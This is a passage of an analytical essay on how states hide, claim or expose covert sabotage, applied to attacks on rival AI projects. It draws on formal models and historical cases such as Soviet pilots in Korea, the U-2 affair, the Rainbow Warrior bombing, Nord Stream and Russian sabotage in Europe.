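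In the model, a rival can also learn from the absence of hostile acts. Because a government loses something by hiding its hostility and often fails to hide it, one that appears cooperative is somewhat more likely to be cooperative. Yoder and Spaniel illustrate this with Germany's efforts to reassure other powers in the July Crisis before the First World War. The reassurance is stronger when the government is more transparent, because a hostile plan would then probably have come to light.

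Sabotage of AI projects may allow little such reassurance. If a target can't tell tampering from ordinary faults, it can infer little from seeing no signs of hostility, and it may take precautions against rivals who have done nothing. The attacker also loses, because good behavior won't reassure a target that doubts all appearances.

Some transparency can benefit even a hostile government. If the target can't infer anything about a government's intentions from what it sees, it defends itself anyway. As what it sees becomes more informative, the target sometimes lowers its guard, which benefits a hostile government that has escaped notice. Beyond a certain point, more transparency mostly raises the chance of being caught, and the benefit shrinks. If responding would not be worthwhile for the target, the hostile government has no reason to hide and pursues its policy openly.

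A public policy can also help conceal a secret one. Joseph and Malis (2026) model a government that can reach its goal by public means or by secret means that an audience disapproves of. Public action may draw attention to the secret policy before it has worked, but afterwards the public action gives observers an innocent explanation for the result. A government that had restricted chip exports to a rival could point to the restrictions if the rival's models fell behind, and fewer people would suspect sabotage.

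### Fighting below the threshold of war

Hidden sabotage belongs to the gray zone, strategists' term for hostile acts between peace and open war. Many officials see gray-zone attacks as a failure of deterrence, because the threat of retaliation didn't prevent them. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which such attacks can also be a partial success for deterrence. A capable state may limit itself to small attacks because it believes the threat of retaliation for a larger one. The paper tests the model on Russian activity since the 1990s and finds that NATO's deterrent threat appears to have restrained part of it.

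If that explanation holds for AI, the target of a covert attack may conclude that its threats work. Carson expected a rival to read the attacker's secrecy as restraint and to respond with restraint. But a rival that reads it as fear of retaliation has good reason to keep making threats, and perhaps to continue its project. The attacker can therefore lose bargaining power even if nobody retaliates. In an essay for Lawfare, Gannon and colleagues described both Russia's shadow war in Ukraine and its later escalation there as symptoms of relative weakness.

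In their model, better tools for limited conflict can lead to more peace, but they can also provoke a challenger to go to war, so there is no simple answer on whether states should build them.

Schram's *When Deterrence Fails* (2020) examines a situation much closer to a race for advanced AI, in which one state is growing stronger. Its rival can accept this, go to war before the growth is complete, or slow it down with low-level attacks that Schram calls "hassling". Only the rival knows how good it is at hassling, so the rising state doesn't know how fast it can grow without provoking hassling or war. Schram finds that a rival that is better at hassling can end up worse off because of how the rising state responds.

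A state that can spoil a rival's training runs has a similar problem. If it reveals this ability, the rival can slow down, but it can also improve its defenses. If it keeps the ability secret, the rival may push ahead faster than it would have dared had it known, and the attacker loses a chance to influence the rival's plans before either side has to fight.

### Claiming an attack in private

An attacker can try to get some of the benefit of a public claim by telling only the target. Poznansky and Perkoski's *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2016) sets out when states might do this. Their framework is verbal rather than mathematical, and they developed it further in a 2018 journal article.

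Formal models separate two decisions about secrecy. Before a cyberattack, the attacker nearly always has to hide its plans, because a target that knew them could fix the weakness in its defenses. After the attack, whether to admit responsibility is a political choice. A state can deny the attack or say nothing, claim it publicly, or claim it privately by leaving a recognizable signature or sending a quiet message.

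Whether an attacker should claim an attack depends largely on whether it needs the target to do something. Espionage, theft and physical disruption can succeed without the victim's cooperation, and claiming responsibility might end the attacker's access. But to force a change of policy, the attacker needs the target to know who is making the threat and to believe that it could strike again. A past attack known to be the attacker's work is good evidence that it could. By this reasoning, a state should stay silent if it only wants to slow a rival's AI project, but make itself known in some way if it wants the rival to abandon the project.

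A public claim improves the attacker's general reputation most, because bystanders also learn what it can do. A private claim reaches only the target, but Poznansky and Perkoski think it is more likely to produce a concession, because the target's leader can give way without public humiliation. They cite Carson's work on collusion between rivals as a reason to expect less escalation from a private claim.

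In the worked example, suppose a private claim deters the target from restarting its project and leaves the delay unchanged, and that this deterrence is worth 10 to the attacker. The claim is then worth making if it raises the overall chance of retaliation by less than 10 percentage points, after accounting for the risk that the target publishes the message.

But a claim may well change the delay. An early claim would send the engineers back to an earlier checkpoint and could undo much of the attack. A later claim avoids this problem, but the target may doubt it, since anyone can take credit for a failure. The attacker would have to prove its involvement, perhaps with details only the saboteur could know, and the proof might help the target find other intrusions. A private claim also does not warn other builders unless the attacker tells them too, and each additional person told could leak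 it.

Blackmail is an exception, because the attacker may not need to give its name. The hackers who broke into Sony Pictures called themselves the Guardians of Peace and threatened reprisals if the company released a film about North Korea's leader. North Korea denied involvement, but Poznansky and Perkoski judge that the coercion partly worked, and one reason they give is that Sony knew what the hackers had taken. A thief holding a company's model weights could likewise threaten to publish them without saying which government, if any, it worked for.

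States that want to influence events without making a demand have less reason to claim responsibility, even in private. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski gave Russia's alleged interference in the 2016 American election as an example. He said that uncertainty about who was responsible made it harder for the United States to respond firmly, and that claiming responsibility would have brought Russia few benefits.

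Private claims are very hard to study. A target that has received one has reason to keep it secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it really doesn't know who attacked it or is only pretending. If the threat works, outsiders may not know there was one. A government that quietly slowed its AI program after such a message would look much like one whose engineers had run into trouble.

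## Archival evidence of rivals keeping each other's secrets

Governments that stay silent about a rival's attack rarely explain why at the time, but their internal papers sometimes become public decades later. Those papers are the main evidence for Carson's theory that rivals hide each other's attacks to keep a war small. His best-known case is the air war over Korea, where American and Soviet pilots fought each other for more than two and a half years without either government admitting it.

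### Soviet pilots in Korea

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. President Harry Truman's advisers assumed that the Soviet Union, which had armed the North, would not fight American forces directly. Moscow hardly reacted to two air clashes between American and Soviet forces that September and October, which seemed to confirm their assumption. On 12 October, the CIA predicted that Soviet leaders would stay out unless they had decided to start a world war.

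A Soviet air corps entered combat the next month and fought until the armistice of July 1953, according to Lineer's *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement* (1993). This is a US Army officer's thesis that relies mainly on American documents. The pilots flew MiG-15 jets from Chinese airfields in Manchuria, and *The Russians in MiG Alley*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes many of their squadrons as elite. Schuessler, in Goddard's roundtable, gives an estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel serving in air combat and anti-aircraft roles over the whole war. Soviet records credit them with destroying 1,097 enemy aircraft.

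Joseph Stalin tried hard to hide the Soviet pilots fighting in the Korean War. One order told them to speak on the radio only in memorized Chinese words. A veteran recalled that this worked until the first real dogfight, when the pilots forgot the Chinese and mostly swore in Russian, according to *Covert Wars, To What End?*, a War on the Rocks review of Carson's book. Stalin also forbade one division's commander, the top Soviet ace of the Second World War, to fly combat missions because he was too famous. The pilots had to stay north of a line between the North Korean cities of Pyongyang and Wonsan. Lineer notes that this put them at a tactical disadvantage but helped Moscow pose as neutral.

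The Soviet military did not keep up this pretense internally. The Soviet Air Forces' *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps* (1953) counted the aircraft shot down and examined why the corps' fighters had become less effective, as a report on any other campaign might.

### What Washington knew

American intelligence noticed a Soviet-controlled radio network in North Korea and Manchuria in January 1951. At the end of March, a CIA (1951) daily report gave the "first acceptable evidence" that Soviet pilots were flying in the war. US Air Force listeners had picked up urgent conversations in excellent Russian between aircraft and ground controllers. One listener recalled in *Korean War*, a history of American radio interception, "We were fighting our own little war with the Soviets." The CIA expected the Soviets to go no further than protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines.

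By March 1952, the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were probably directing the whole air war from a joint headquarters in the Manchurian city of Mukden, according to a CIA (1952) report. In other memos from that winter, cited by Winter-Levy, the CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat missions. That July, the CIA's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* described a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union.

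According to the July estimate, Moscow almost certainly believed it could send more aircraft, using the same methods, without serious risk. This is the drawback Carson saw in collusion, but Washington still kept quiet.

The secret that Soviet pilots fought in Korea was never fully kept. Press' *Soviet Pilots in Korea* (1953), a New Zealand newspaper report from two months after the armistice, mentions many earlier reports of Russian pilots. It also quotes the commander of the US Fifth Air Force, who had just told journalists that whole formations of Russian-flown MiGs had fought American jets. Winter-Levy's claim that Washington preserved the Soviet secret for half a century is therefore truer of the intelligence files than of the basic fact, which an attentive newspaper reader could have known in 1953. During the war, the public lacked official confirmation.

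### Why Washington stayed silent

According to Lineer, the State Department drew up the policy of concealment and coordinated it with other agencies. He writes that Truman's officials accused Moscow of every sin except fighting in the war. But he could not establish when Truman's National Security Council (NSC) received confirmation of the Soviet role, and the document he cites for the policy is the minutes of a November 1953 meeting, held after Truman had left office.

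He therefore reconstructs the reasoning. He supposes that the NSC compared three options:

- It could publish the evidence, but public anger would probably force Truman to seek a declaration of war.
- It could do nothing, but then an accidental disclosure might have the same result.
- It could actively hide the evidence, which is what he thinks it chose to do.

This is very close to the theory Carson published 25 years later, but it is one officer's idea of what Truman's advisers might have thought.

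Carson found documents that bear more directly on the motive. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, worried that hawks would push the United States into further military operations in Korea. His colleague John Davies wrote that the Kremlin must know it was playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy", but he was explaining why Moscow would hesitate to send its own forces, not advising Washington to conceal them. Another State Department memo recommended staying free to take limited action against Soviet forces without a declaration of war from Congress. So silence may have protected the administration from legislators who wanted a say as well as from hawks who wanted a bigger war. These papers show that officials feared a wider war and knew that public anger could help cause one, but linking those fears to the decision to hide the pilots takes some inference.

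The United States also had more ordinary reasons to stay silent. Much of the evidence came from intercepted radio traffic, and publishing it would have revealed to Moscow that the Americans were listening. Without it, Lineer notes, Washington might not have been able to answer a Soviet denial. The United States was also short of troops. Its planners thought they needed at least two years to rebuild their forces for a world war, and *Davy Crockett and the Boy Scouts* (2024) argues that by late 1952 the American army in Korea was too weak to coerce China or North Korea. American leaders responded by publicly proposing escalation, which fits poorly with the claim that the government wanted to keep the public calm.

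Dwight Eisenhower won the presidency in 1952 after a campaign in which his party accused Truman of appeasement, but he kept the Soviet secret and sought a truce. Minutes of a May 1953 NSC meeting show that his advisers were wary of extending the war beyond Korea because they expected the Soviets to intervene and thought a general war was a real possibility. In that discussion, Eisenhower worried about dovish opinion abroad. He told them that many Europeans considered a global war worse than surrendering to communism, and that the United States could not do without its allies.

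Returning American prisoners then told stories of Russians in Korea, so Washington could no longer stay completely silent. In December 1953, after the fighting had stopped, the American ambassador to the United Nations accused Soviet officers of running the camps where thousands of prisoners had died, but he left out the air war. One reason appears in a letter written two weeks earlier by Charles Norberg, who chaired the government's working group on prisoners. He understood that officials were holding back the evidence about Soviet troops in case they needed it for a rebuttal, and he supplied agreed figures of up to 20,000 troops in the summer of 1951 and up to 10,000 in May 1953.

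### Vietnam

Soviet crews also fired missiles at American bombers over North Vietnam. Lineer quotes a 1992 Russian press article claiming that Soviet soldiers shot down the first of these bombers. Moscow hid this role from the public, and Carson counts the American response as another case of a government colluding with a rival whose intervention it had detected.

Evidence from the Soviet side is still limited. Dan Reiter noted in Goddard's roundtable that there is no official Soviet account and no reliable count of the Soviet troops involved or killed. It is also unclear how much the Soviets trained Vietnamese crews and how much they operated the missile batteries themselves. Reiter offers a simpler reason why the Soviets could keep their role small and hidden, which is that North Vietnam was holding its own and didn't need a large rescue.

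President Lyndon Johnson fought openly in South and North Vietnam but covertly in Laos. Carson interprets this as a way to look firm at home while keeping the riskier operations out of sight. That fits his theory, but he also cites American entry into Vietnam as a case of secrecy aimed at doves, so we can't tell from the secrecy alone which group the administration feared.

### Afghanistan

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States sent covert aid to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. According to War on the Rocks, American officials kept the aid small and secret because they feared that exposure would provoke a Soviet attack on Pakistan. Moscow knew about the aid, but because it was secret, Moscow did not face an open challenge and Pakistan could deny its part.

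In March 1985, President Ronald Reagan signed a directive that authorized more sophisticated weapons. The American aim changed from harassing the Soviet army to forcing it out. Modern weapons draw more attention than small sums of money, so the operation became harder to deny. The press covered it widely, and Carson classes it as an open secret. He thinks the coverage weakened the protection against escalation but did not remove it, and that it reassured American hawks that Reagan was doing something.

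Officials here expressed fear of the Soviet response, and hardly any of pressure from the American public. What happened after 1985 is also ambiguous. The United States did much more, with much less secrecy, and the Soviet Union still did not invade Pakistan. The remaining official silence may have helped, or American officials may have overestimated the danger from the start. Moscow may simply not have wanted a second war while it was struggling with the first.

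### Iranian weapons in Iraq

Iran secretly armed Shiite militias that fought American troops in Iraq after the invasion of 2003. The Bush administration knew about Iran's role and at first concealed it. Carson described this to E-International Relations as collusion "for a time". In 2007 the administration publicized the Iranian support.

Here the public did learn of a hidden attack while the fighting continued. In the War on the Rocks review, Christopher Preble points out that the disclosure produced no surge of public support for escalation, let alone for war with Iran, although Iran had helped to kill hundreds, if not thousands, of American troops. He concludes that ordinary Americans are less hawkish than Carson's theory supposes.

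The case counts against the theory, though perhaps less than Preble thinks. By 2007 Americans had been fighting in Iraq for four years and many were tired of it, so the same news might have had more effect in 2003. Leaders can also fear a public reaction that never comes. But then the danger that secrecy protects them from is imaginary, and a government attacked openly might find it easier to hold back than it expected.

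### The limits of archival inference

Archives are better evidence of what governments knew and wanted than of what their secrecy achieved. Even the 12 interventions that Carson's theory explains correctly show only why governments hid or exposed them, not that the wars would have grown if the secrets had come out.

Reiter warns that the record has gaps, because a state that wants secrecy during an operation usually wants it afterwards too and may destroy the papers. He expects the evidence to be thinnest for operations that are recent, small or run by authoritarian governments, as many attacks on AI projects would be. Memoirs don't reliably fill the gaps. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, recalled Stalin saying that the country would take no part in the Korean War. Lineer suggests that Khrushchev either didn't know about the Soviet air corps that fought there or was still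 helping to cover it up.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Carson's theory covers local wars that had not already become large, and none of the wars he studied turned into a general war between the major powers. Suppose governments hid 20 attacks on their rivals, of which 15 led only to limited conflict and 5 led to open war. A historian who looked only at limited wars would find 15 successes and no failures. An operation that newspapers exposed in its first week might also be missing, because historians would remember it as a public crisis rather than a secret war.

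Weeks's doubt about regime type is part of a wider problem. Leaders partly create the risk of escalation when they choose a dangerous intervention, and whatever made them take that risk could also have made them secretive. Carson answered that the risk also depends on opponents and third parties, which is true but only reduces the problem.

Nuclear deterrence, rather than secrecy, may have kept some of these wars small, but it can't explain all of them. Before any Soviet pilot had fought in Korea, Truman's NSC already expected Stalin to avoid a world war because of the US advantage in nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons when it armed the Iraqi militias, and nobody had them during the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939, when Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all intervened covertly. Winter-Levy describes unusually direct evidence from that war that a government worried about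 another country's public. Records show Nazi Germany tracking the Soviet role in Spain and adjusting its own so as not to embolden hawks in France and Britain.

Weak interests, which Schuessler emphasized, are harder to rule out. Preble observes that the survival of Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union never depended on who won in Spain.

### How an attack on an AI project differs

Lineer, unlike Preble, thinks each side considered defeat in Korea unacceptable. But both could accept a draw, and in 1953 they did, with the country still divided. A race for superintelligence may not allow a draw, so the target of an attack would have to decide whether staying silent was worth the lost time, a decision no American president faced over the MiGs.

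The limits in Korea were also visible. American commanders could see for months that Soviet pilots stayed in the north, and could reasonably infer that Moscow wanted to contain the war. But a government that finds tampering in one training run can't see what limits the saboteur has set, and may not know which other systems the saboteur has reached.

In all these wars, soldiers fought on somebody else's territory. An AI company's data centers are mostly in its home country, so an attack on them would start on a rival's home territory, which the powers in Korea took care to avoid. American spy flights along and over Soviet borders are a closer parallel. Lineer cites press reports that at least 252 American airmen were shot down on such flights between 1950 and 1970, and that Washington publicly admitted only the loss of a U-2 in 1960. Two nuclear powers could evidently keep quiet about repeated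 intrusions on home territory, even deadly ones. But those flights gathered intelligence and left Soviet weapons programs undamaged, so Moscow had less to lose by ignoring them than would a government whose most important AI project had just failed.

The witnesses would be different too. Soviet pilots and American radio operators were under military orders. The returning prisoners were the first large group of witnesses whom Washington could not easily silence, and within months their stories had forced it to admit part of the truth. Engineers at a private AI company would be similarly hard to silence, and they would be witnesses from the first day.

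## Open secrets and exposed operations

If engineers at an AI company told the press which government had sabotaged their work, that government could still refuse to admit it. States have often kept up such refusals long after anyone believed them. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that plausible deniability, the ability to deny an operation and be believed, was often a fiction even during the Cold War. They think leaders kept ordering covert operations because a state can gain even from an open secret, which they call implausible deniability.

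A 1948 US directive defined covert operations as ones whose sponsor outsiders can't identify and which the government can "plausibly disclaim" if someone uncovers them. But before Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, several American newspapers had reported that the CIA was training them. In the 1980s, senators toured the Afghan border to see the resistance that the CIA was arming, supposedly in secret.

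British officials were more realistic. In 1964, a government committee distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's involvement, from "deniable" ones, in which some evidence indicated that Britain was probably involved but ministers could still risk denying it in Parliament or at the United Nations. By that standard, the spoiled training run described earlier is untraceable and the data center fire is only deniable.

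Cormac and Aldrich's examples are mostly paramilitary campaigns, some with secret armies of up to 40,000 people. A few intruders on a computer network are easier to hide. Cormac and Aldrich also accept that the best-hidden operations may never have come to light, so secrecy probably fails less often than the known cases suggest.

### What a state gains and loses by not admitting an attack

One benefit of leaving an operation unacknowledged is that the other side has room to hold back. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. Moscow had not acknowledged them, and Cormac and Aldrich think this helped to defuse a possible crisis. The silence benefited Moscow because it had no official soldiers to avenge.

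Official silence also gives a government some legal and political cover. Unnamed American officials described the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen favorably to reporters and mentioned that Yemen had consented. Because Washington never formally acknowledged the program, it technically kept its promise to hide Yemen's part, and watchdog groups struggled to learn how many civilians had died or what the legal reasoning was.

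The formal models suggested that a hidden attack deters nobody, but an attack that is an open secret can deter even if its sponsor says nothing. Cormac and Aldrich interpret Israel's unacknowledged 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian reactor as a warning to Iran, which could work only if Iran knew who was responsible. Egypt's president knew enough about Britain's secret war in Yemen to send its organizers a Christmas card. But such messages can fail to get through. British raids on Indonesia had little deterrent effect because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor.

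A government can take credit for more than it has done. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance, although Britain was doing less than his refusal implied. He thought a denial would reduce the pressure on Moscow to negotiate and make Britain look weak at home.

Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, calls true secrecy a disadvantage. In his view, governments draw their power to act from audiences such as voters and security officials, who want to see a threat dealt with, so an action with no visible effect is no better than inaction. Sabotage of an AI project is a counterexample, because the attacker gains the delay whether or not anyone hears about it.

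Attackers also lose some control when their operations are open secrets. Cormac and Aldrich warn that rumors of plots can confuse an adversary for a while but raise tension over time. After the invasion of Iraq, some Iraqis believed that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers to make them look bad.

The argument for deliberate exposure is hard to test. OUPblog applied it to the 2018 poisoning of Sergei Skripal, suggesting that if Russia was responsible, it chose a traceable nerve agent to send a message, and that its refusal to admit the attack limited the British response. But a careless attempt at secrecy would have left the same evidence. The response was also large by peacetime standards, though well short of force. Britain and more than 20 other countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats.

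### Neither confirming nor denying

A state accused of a cyberattack can also respond without admitting or denying it. Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, found that accused states typically refuse to comment or give a "non-denial denial", a statement that sounds like a denial but is not one. This avoids the risk that an open admission could cause escalation. It also keeps the state under suspicion, so rivals may think it more capable and more determined. It can make the state's allies look more capable too, which strengthens deterrence.

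Refusing to comment has an advantage over lying, because nobody can later disprove it. But the government has to do it every time. If it denies the operations it had nothing to do with and stays silent about the rest, people will take its silence as an admission. Cormac and Aldrich cite Alexandra Perina, a former State Department lawyer, on this problem. An official who truthfully denied sabotaging one AI company would make the next "no comment" much more revealing.

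An attacker that remains a suspect also risks being blamed for somebody else's attack, a danger that Baliga and colleagues identified. The policy is of little use when the target has noticed nothing, since nobody will ask the attacker to comment.

### Russian sabotage in Europe

Russia's alleged sabotage campaign in Europe is a test case for what happens when open secrets accumulate. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have blamed Russia, which denies responsibility, for arson, explosions and other attacks, many of them on companies and transport links that help supply Ukraine.

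European countries expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, so Moscow turned to local recruits. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) cites figures from the risk firm Dragonfly showing that Russian officers carried out 64% of incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Some recruits don't know what is in the packages they carry. *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment*, a guest commentary for the British defense institute RUSI, argues that such methods restore a "veneer of plausible deniability".

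Proxies make it hard to punish the state that sponsors them. Sukin and Hedgecock point out that retaliating against a proxy does little harm to its sponsor, so the attacked state must either accept a weak response or escalate. Police made arrests in 16 of the 29 incidents recorded in Poland between October 2025 and September 2026, according to Blick's *Russland-Sabotage*. That is a good clearance rate for arson and bombing, but the people who gave the orders were mostly out of reach in Russia.

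The number of attacks has risen, though unevenly. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, found that recorded Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024 (bne IntelliNews, *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says*, 2026). Another analyst found only four cases of actual or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025. Western countermeasures were probably part of the reason, though this is difficult to prove (Small Wars Journal, 2025).

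The lull did not last, and in November 2026 the IISS reported that sabotage had risen 16% in the year to September. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* reports that arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11. Arson made up 7% of all recorded incidents in the earlier year and 16% in the later one, which implies that the total fell from about 100 to about 90. Russia's recorded activity therefore declined somewhat but became more violent.

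These figures depend heavily on what researchers count. A think tank in The Hague linked Russia to 151 operations in the four years since the invasion, according to The Moscow Times, while the IISS counted 61 incidents in the last four months of 2025. Dragonfly's estimate of a 62% rise covers hybrid attacks, a broader category than sabotage. Attribution is also uncertain. *Tracking the hybrid threats linked to Russia across Europe* (Flannery and Lopez Garrido, 2026) notes that many reported incidents remain unexplained, and the IISS's *Russia UAV campaign over Europe* judges only that the Kremlin was "highly likely" to be behind drone flights over a dozen NATO countries and Ireland.

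European governments have answered with expulsions, arrests and closed consulates rather than force. Adevărul's *Patru scenarii despre războiul Rusiei împotriva Europei până în 2029* reports that the IISS found no state had set clear red lines and that avoiding escalation remained the main concern. So the open secret has protected Russia from military retaliation, as Cormac and Aldrich would expect. But it has not made Europe give way. Military aid to Ukraine continues, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain* reports that European defense spending rose 12.6% in 2025.

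Mild responses may have encouraged Russia to go further, which is the drawback Carson saw in collusion. The evidence fits that explanation but can't confirm it, because nobody can observe what Russia would have done if Europe had retaliated. Russia may have escalated because the war in Ukraine was going badly or because it had found better recruits, and a harsher European response might have provoked worse attacks.

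Keeping the conflict limited has also depended partly on luck. On August 4, 2026, a drone carrying explosives that had failed to detonate turned up at Leipzig airport near a cargo plane used for deliveries to Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year*. The IISS warns that an attack with many deaths, even unintended ones, could lead to demands for retaliation and split European governments. If those governments have not agreed on a response beforehand, they will have to decide on one while the public is mourning.

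The institute therefore wants NATO members to declare in advance how they would respond to each level of harm. The Hindustan Times editorial *Russia Escalates Attacks on Europe* objects that such a declaration may suggest that lesser attacks are tolerable and would limit leaders' options. It favors confiscating frozen Russian assets now instead. Governments that want to protect data centers from a rival's sabotage would face the same choice. An attacker who has set several fires without killing anyone can't be sure that the next building will be empty.

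### The U-2, exposed by its target

Many of the European attacks were public from the moment they happened. Exposure can be a bigger shock when an operation has been hidden from the public for years. The clearest example is the U-2, an American spy plane. It took photographs and damaged nothing, but its flights violated Soviet airspace.

Soviet radar tracked the flights from the first one in 1956. Moscow protested through diplomatic channels but told its own people little, since it had no means of shooting the planes down. That changed on May 1, 1960, when a missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk and the Soviets captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. (Their missiles also killed a Soviet fighter pilot by mistake, which they kept quiet.)

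American officials assumed that Powers was dead and said that a weather plane had strayed off course. On May 5, Nikita Khrushchev announced that Soviet forces had shot down an American plane but did not mention the pilot. American officials then repeated their story in more detail. On May 7, Khrushchev revealed that he had both Powers and the plane's cameras.

The State Department then conceded that the plane had probably been spying but claimed that nobody in Washington had authorized the flight. Khrushchev said he was willing to believe that President Eisenhower had not known. Eisenhower could have accepted this excuse, but he would have been admitting that he didn't control his own spy planes, an alarming admission from a nuclear power. On May 11, he publicly took responsibility and defended the flights as necessary.

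Five days later, at a summit in Paris, Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower apologize and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but refused to apologize. The summit collapsed, and Khrushchev withdrew an invitation for Eisenhower to visit the Soviet Union. Moscow threatened countries that had hosted the planes but attacked none of them.

The Soviet government had known about the U-2 flights for almost four years, so attribution alone did not cause the crisis. Then Khrushchev made the flights public and, within days, Eisenhower acknowledged them. Khrushchev had offered Eisenhower an excuse, which suggests that the acknowledgement mattered. But once Khrushchev had told the Soviet public about the plane, he would have found it hard to negotiate as though nothing had happened, so we can't tell from this case whether the publicity or the acknowledgement mattered more.

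### The Rainbow Warrior, exposed by police

French intelligence agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, New Zealand, on July 10, 1985. The environmental group had planned to use it to protest French nuclear tests in the Pacific. A photographer, Fernando Pereira, drowned.

The ship's owner, like most AI companies, was a private organization, and the local police investigated the attack. Within two days they were holding two French agents who had been posing as a Swiss couple. France denied any involvement, and an official French inquiry concluded in August that the government had not ordered the attack. In September, the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that another team of agents had sunk the ship. The defense minister resigned, the head of the intelligence service lost his job, and on September 22 Prime Minister Laurent Fabius admitted that French agents had acted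 on orders.

The two agents in custody pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and a New Zealand court sentenced them to ten years in prison. France obstructed some imports from New Zealand to get them back. Both governments asked the UN secretary-general to settle the dispute. In July 1986 he ruled that France should apologize and pay New Zealand $7 million, and that the agents should spend three years on a French military base in the Pacific. France let both leave before the three years were up.

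The affair badly damaged France's credibility and its relations with New Zealand, but France continued its nuclear tests. New Zealand was a small, friendly country that could not have used force against France, so the case is weak evidence about how a major rival would respond. It is more useful for understanding the effects of arrests. They directed public anger toward a trial rather than demands for a military response, but they also made it difficult for New Zealand's government to settle the matter quietly. A government whose police arrested a saboteur at an AI company would have less choice about keeping the attack secret.

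### Nord Stream, exposed by journalists and investigators

On September 26, 2022, explosions wrecked three of the four Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea to carry Russian gas to Germany. Nobody died, and the pipelines were not delivering gas at the time. Many people in the West at first suspected Russia, while Russia blamed Britain and the United States.

In March 2023, American and German journalists reported evidence that pointed to a pro-Ukrainian group, apparently using a rented yacht, as the saboteurs of the Nord Stream pipelines. Ukraine denied responsibility. Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations in February 2024 without publicly naming a culprit, but Germany continued its own. German prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Ukrainian diver in 2024, but a Polish court refused to hand him over in October 2025. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the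 problem with the pipeline was that it had been built. Italy extradited another Ukrainian suspect to Germany in November 2025.

Germany kept arming Ukraine. Russia asked the UN Security Council to set up an international inquiry but won only three votes. Any Russian retaliation against Ukraine would be impossible to distinguish from the full-scale war the two countries were already fighting.

The evidence emerged in fragments over three years, and Germany's government never had to respond to a single dramatic disclosure. By the time the first reports appeared, the government had found other gas supplies and committed itself to Ukraine's defense. A quick response would also have been risky, because early suspicion fell on Russia and a government that retaliated in the first week might well have hit the wrong country.

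### Why the responses differed

| | U-2 | *Rainbow Warrior* | Nord Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who revealed the sponsor or suspects | The target's leader | Police, then journalists | Journalists, then prosecutors |
| Deaths publicly known | None | One | None |
| First official account | False story about a weather plane | Denial | Denials by all the accused |
| Time until admission | Six days after Khrushchev's announcement | About ten weeks after the attack | No admission |
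| Main response | Collapse of a summit | Prison sentences, apology and payment | Arrests and extradition requests |

Governments' responses seem to have depended on when an operation was exposed as well as on whether anyone died. Pereira's death turned the destruction of a ship into a homicide case, which limited what New Zealand could overlook. The U-2 exposure had the gravest diplomatic consequences even though nobody was known to have died. Khrushchev disclosed it just before a summit that both sides had spent months preparing, whereas the Nord Stream reports came too late to change German policy much. An AI company's government would probably react more strongly to sabotage discovered during an important training run than to the same sabotage discovered two years later, when the model was obsolete.

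The first lie made matters worse in both older cases. The weather-plane story let Khrushchev humiliate Washington twice, first with the plane and then with the pilot. France's denials helped turn an intelligence failure into a political scandal. A refusal to comment would have avoided the lies, but the Soviet Union could still have produced the captured pilot, and New Zealand would still have held the two French agents.

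A later admission can make a dispute harder or easier to contain. Eisenhower's took away Khrushchev's excuse for moderation, while Fabius's made it easier to negotiate a settlement. One likely reason is that Eisenhower defended the flights, whereas France eventually apologized. An attacker who admits to sabotaging an AI project and defends the sabotage as necessary also implies that it may attack again.

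The U-2 case was the only one in which the target's leader chose the publicity, and it produced the sharpest break between governments. New Zealand's prime minister and Germany's chancellor had much less control over what became public. Publicity may have increased the pressure on Khrushchev. But a leader who publicizes an attack may already want a confrontation, in which case the publicity results from his intentions rather than causing them.

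It is even harder to say whether exposure provoked a stronger response than an openly claimed act would have. The United States never announced that it would fly over the Soviet Union without permission, so there is no open equivalent to compare with the U-2 flights. In 1995, French commandos used tear gas to board a later Greenpeace ship, also named *Rainbow Warrior*, near the same nuclear test site. France acted openly, and the response was mostly protest. But the commandos did not sink the ship or kill anyone, which could explain the milder response even if secrecy played no part.

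The nearest comparison to Nord Stream, however, suggests that an openly acknowledged attack can draw a penalty that an unclaimed one avoids. In August 2025, Ukraine openly attacked the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil to Hungary and Slovakia. Within days, Hungary banned the responsible Ukrainian drone commander from entering the country. Germany imposed no comparable penalty on Ukrainian officials in the months after the Nord Stream explosions, when it did not know who was responsible. But Hungary's government was already on bad terms with Kyiv and was still buying the oil, while Germany was one of Ukraine's main supporters and had stopped receiving gas through Nord Stream. A fair test would need two similar attacks on the same country, one claimed and one exposed, and these cases include no such pair.

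## Why attacked states hide or play down sabotage

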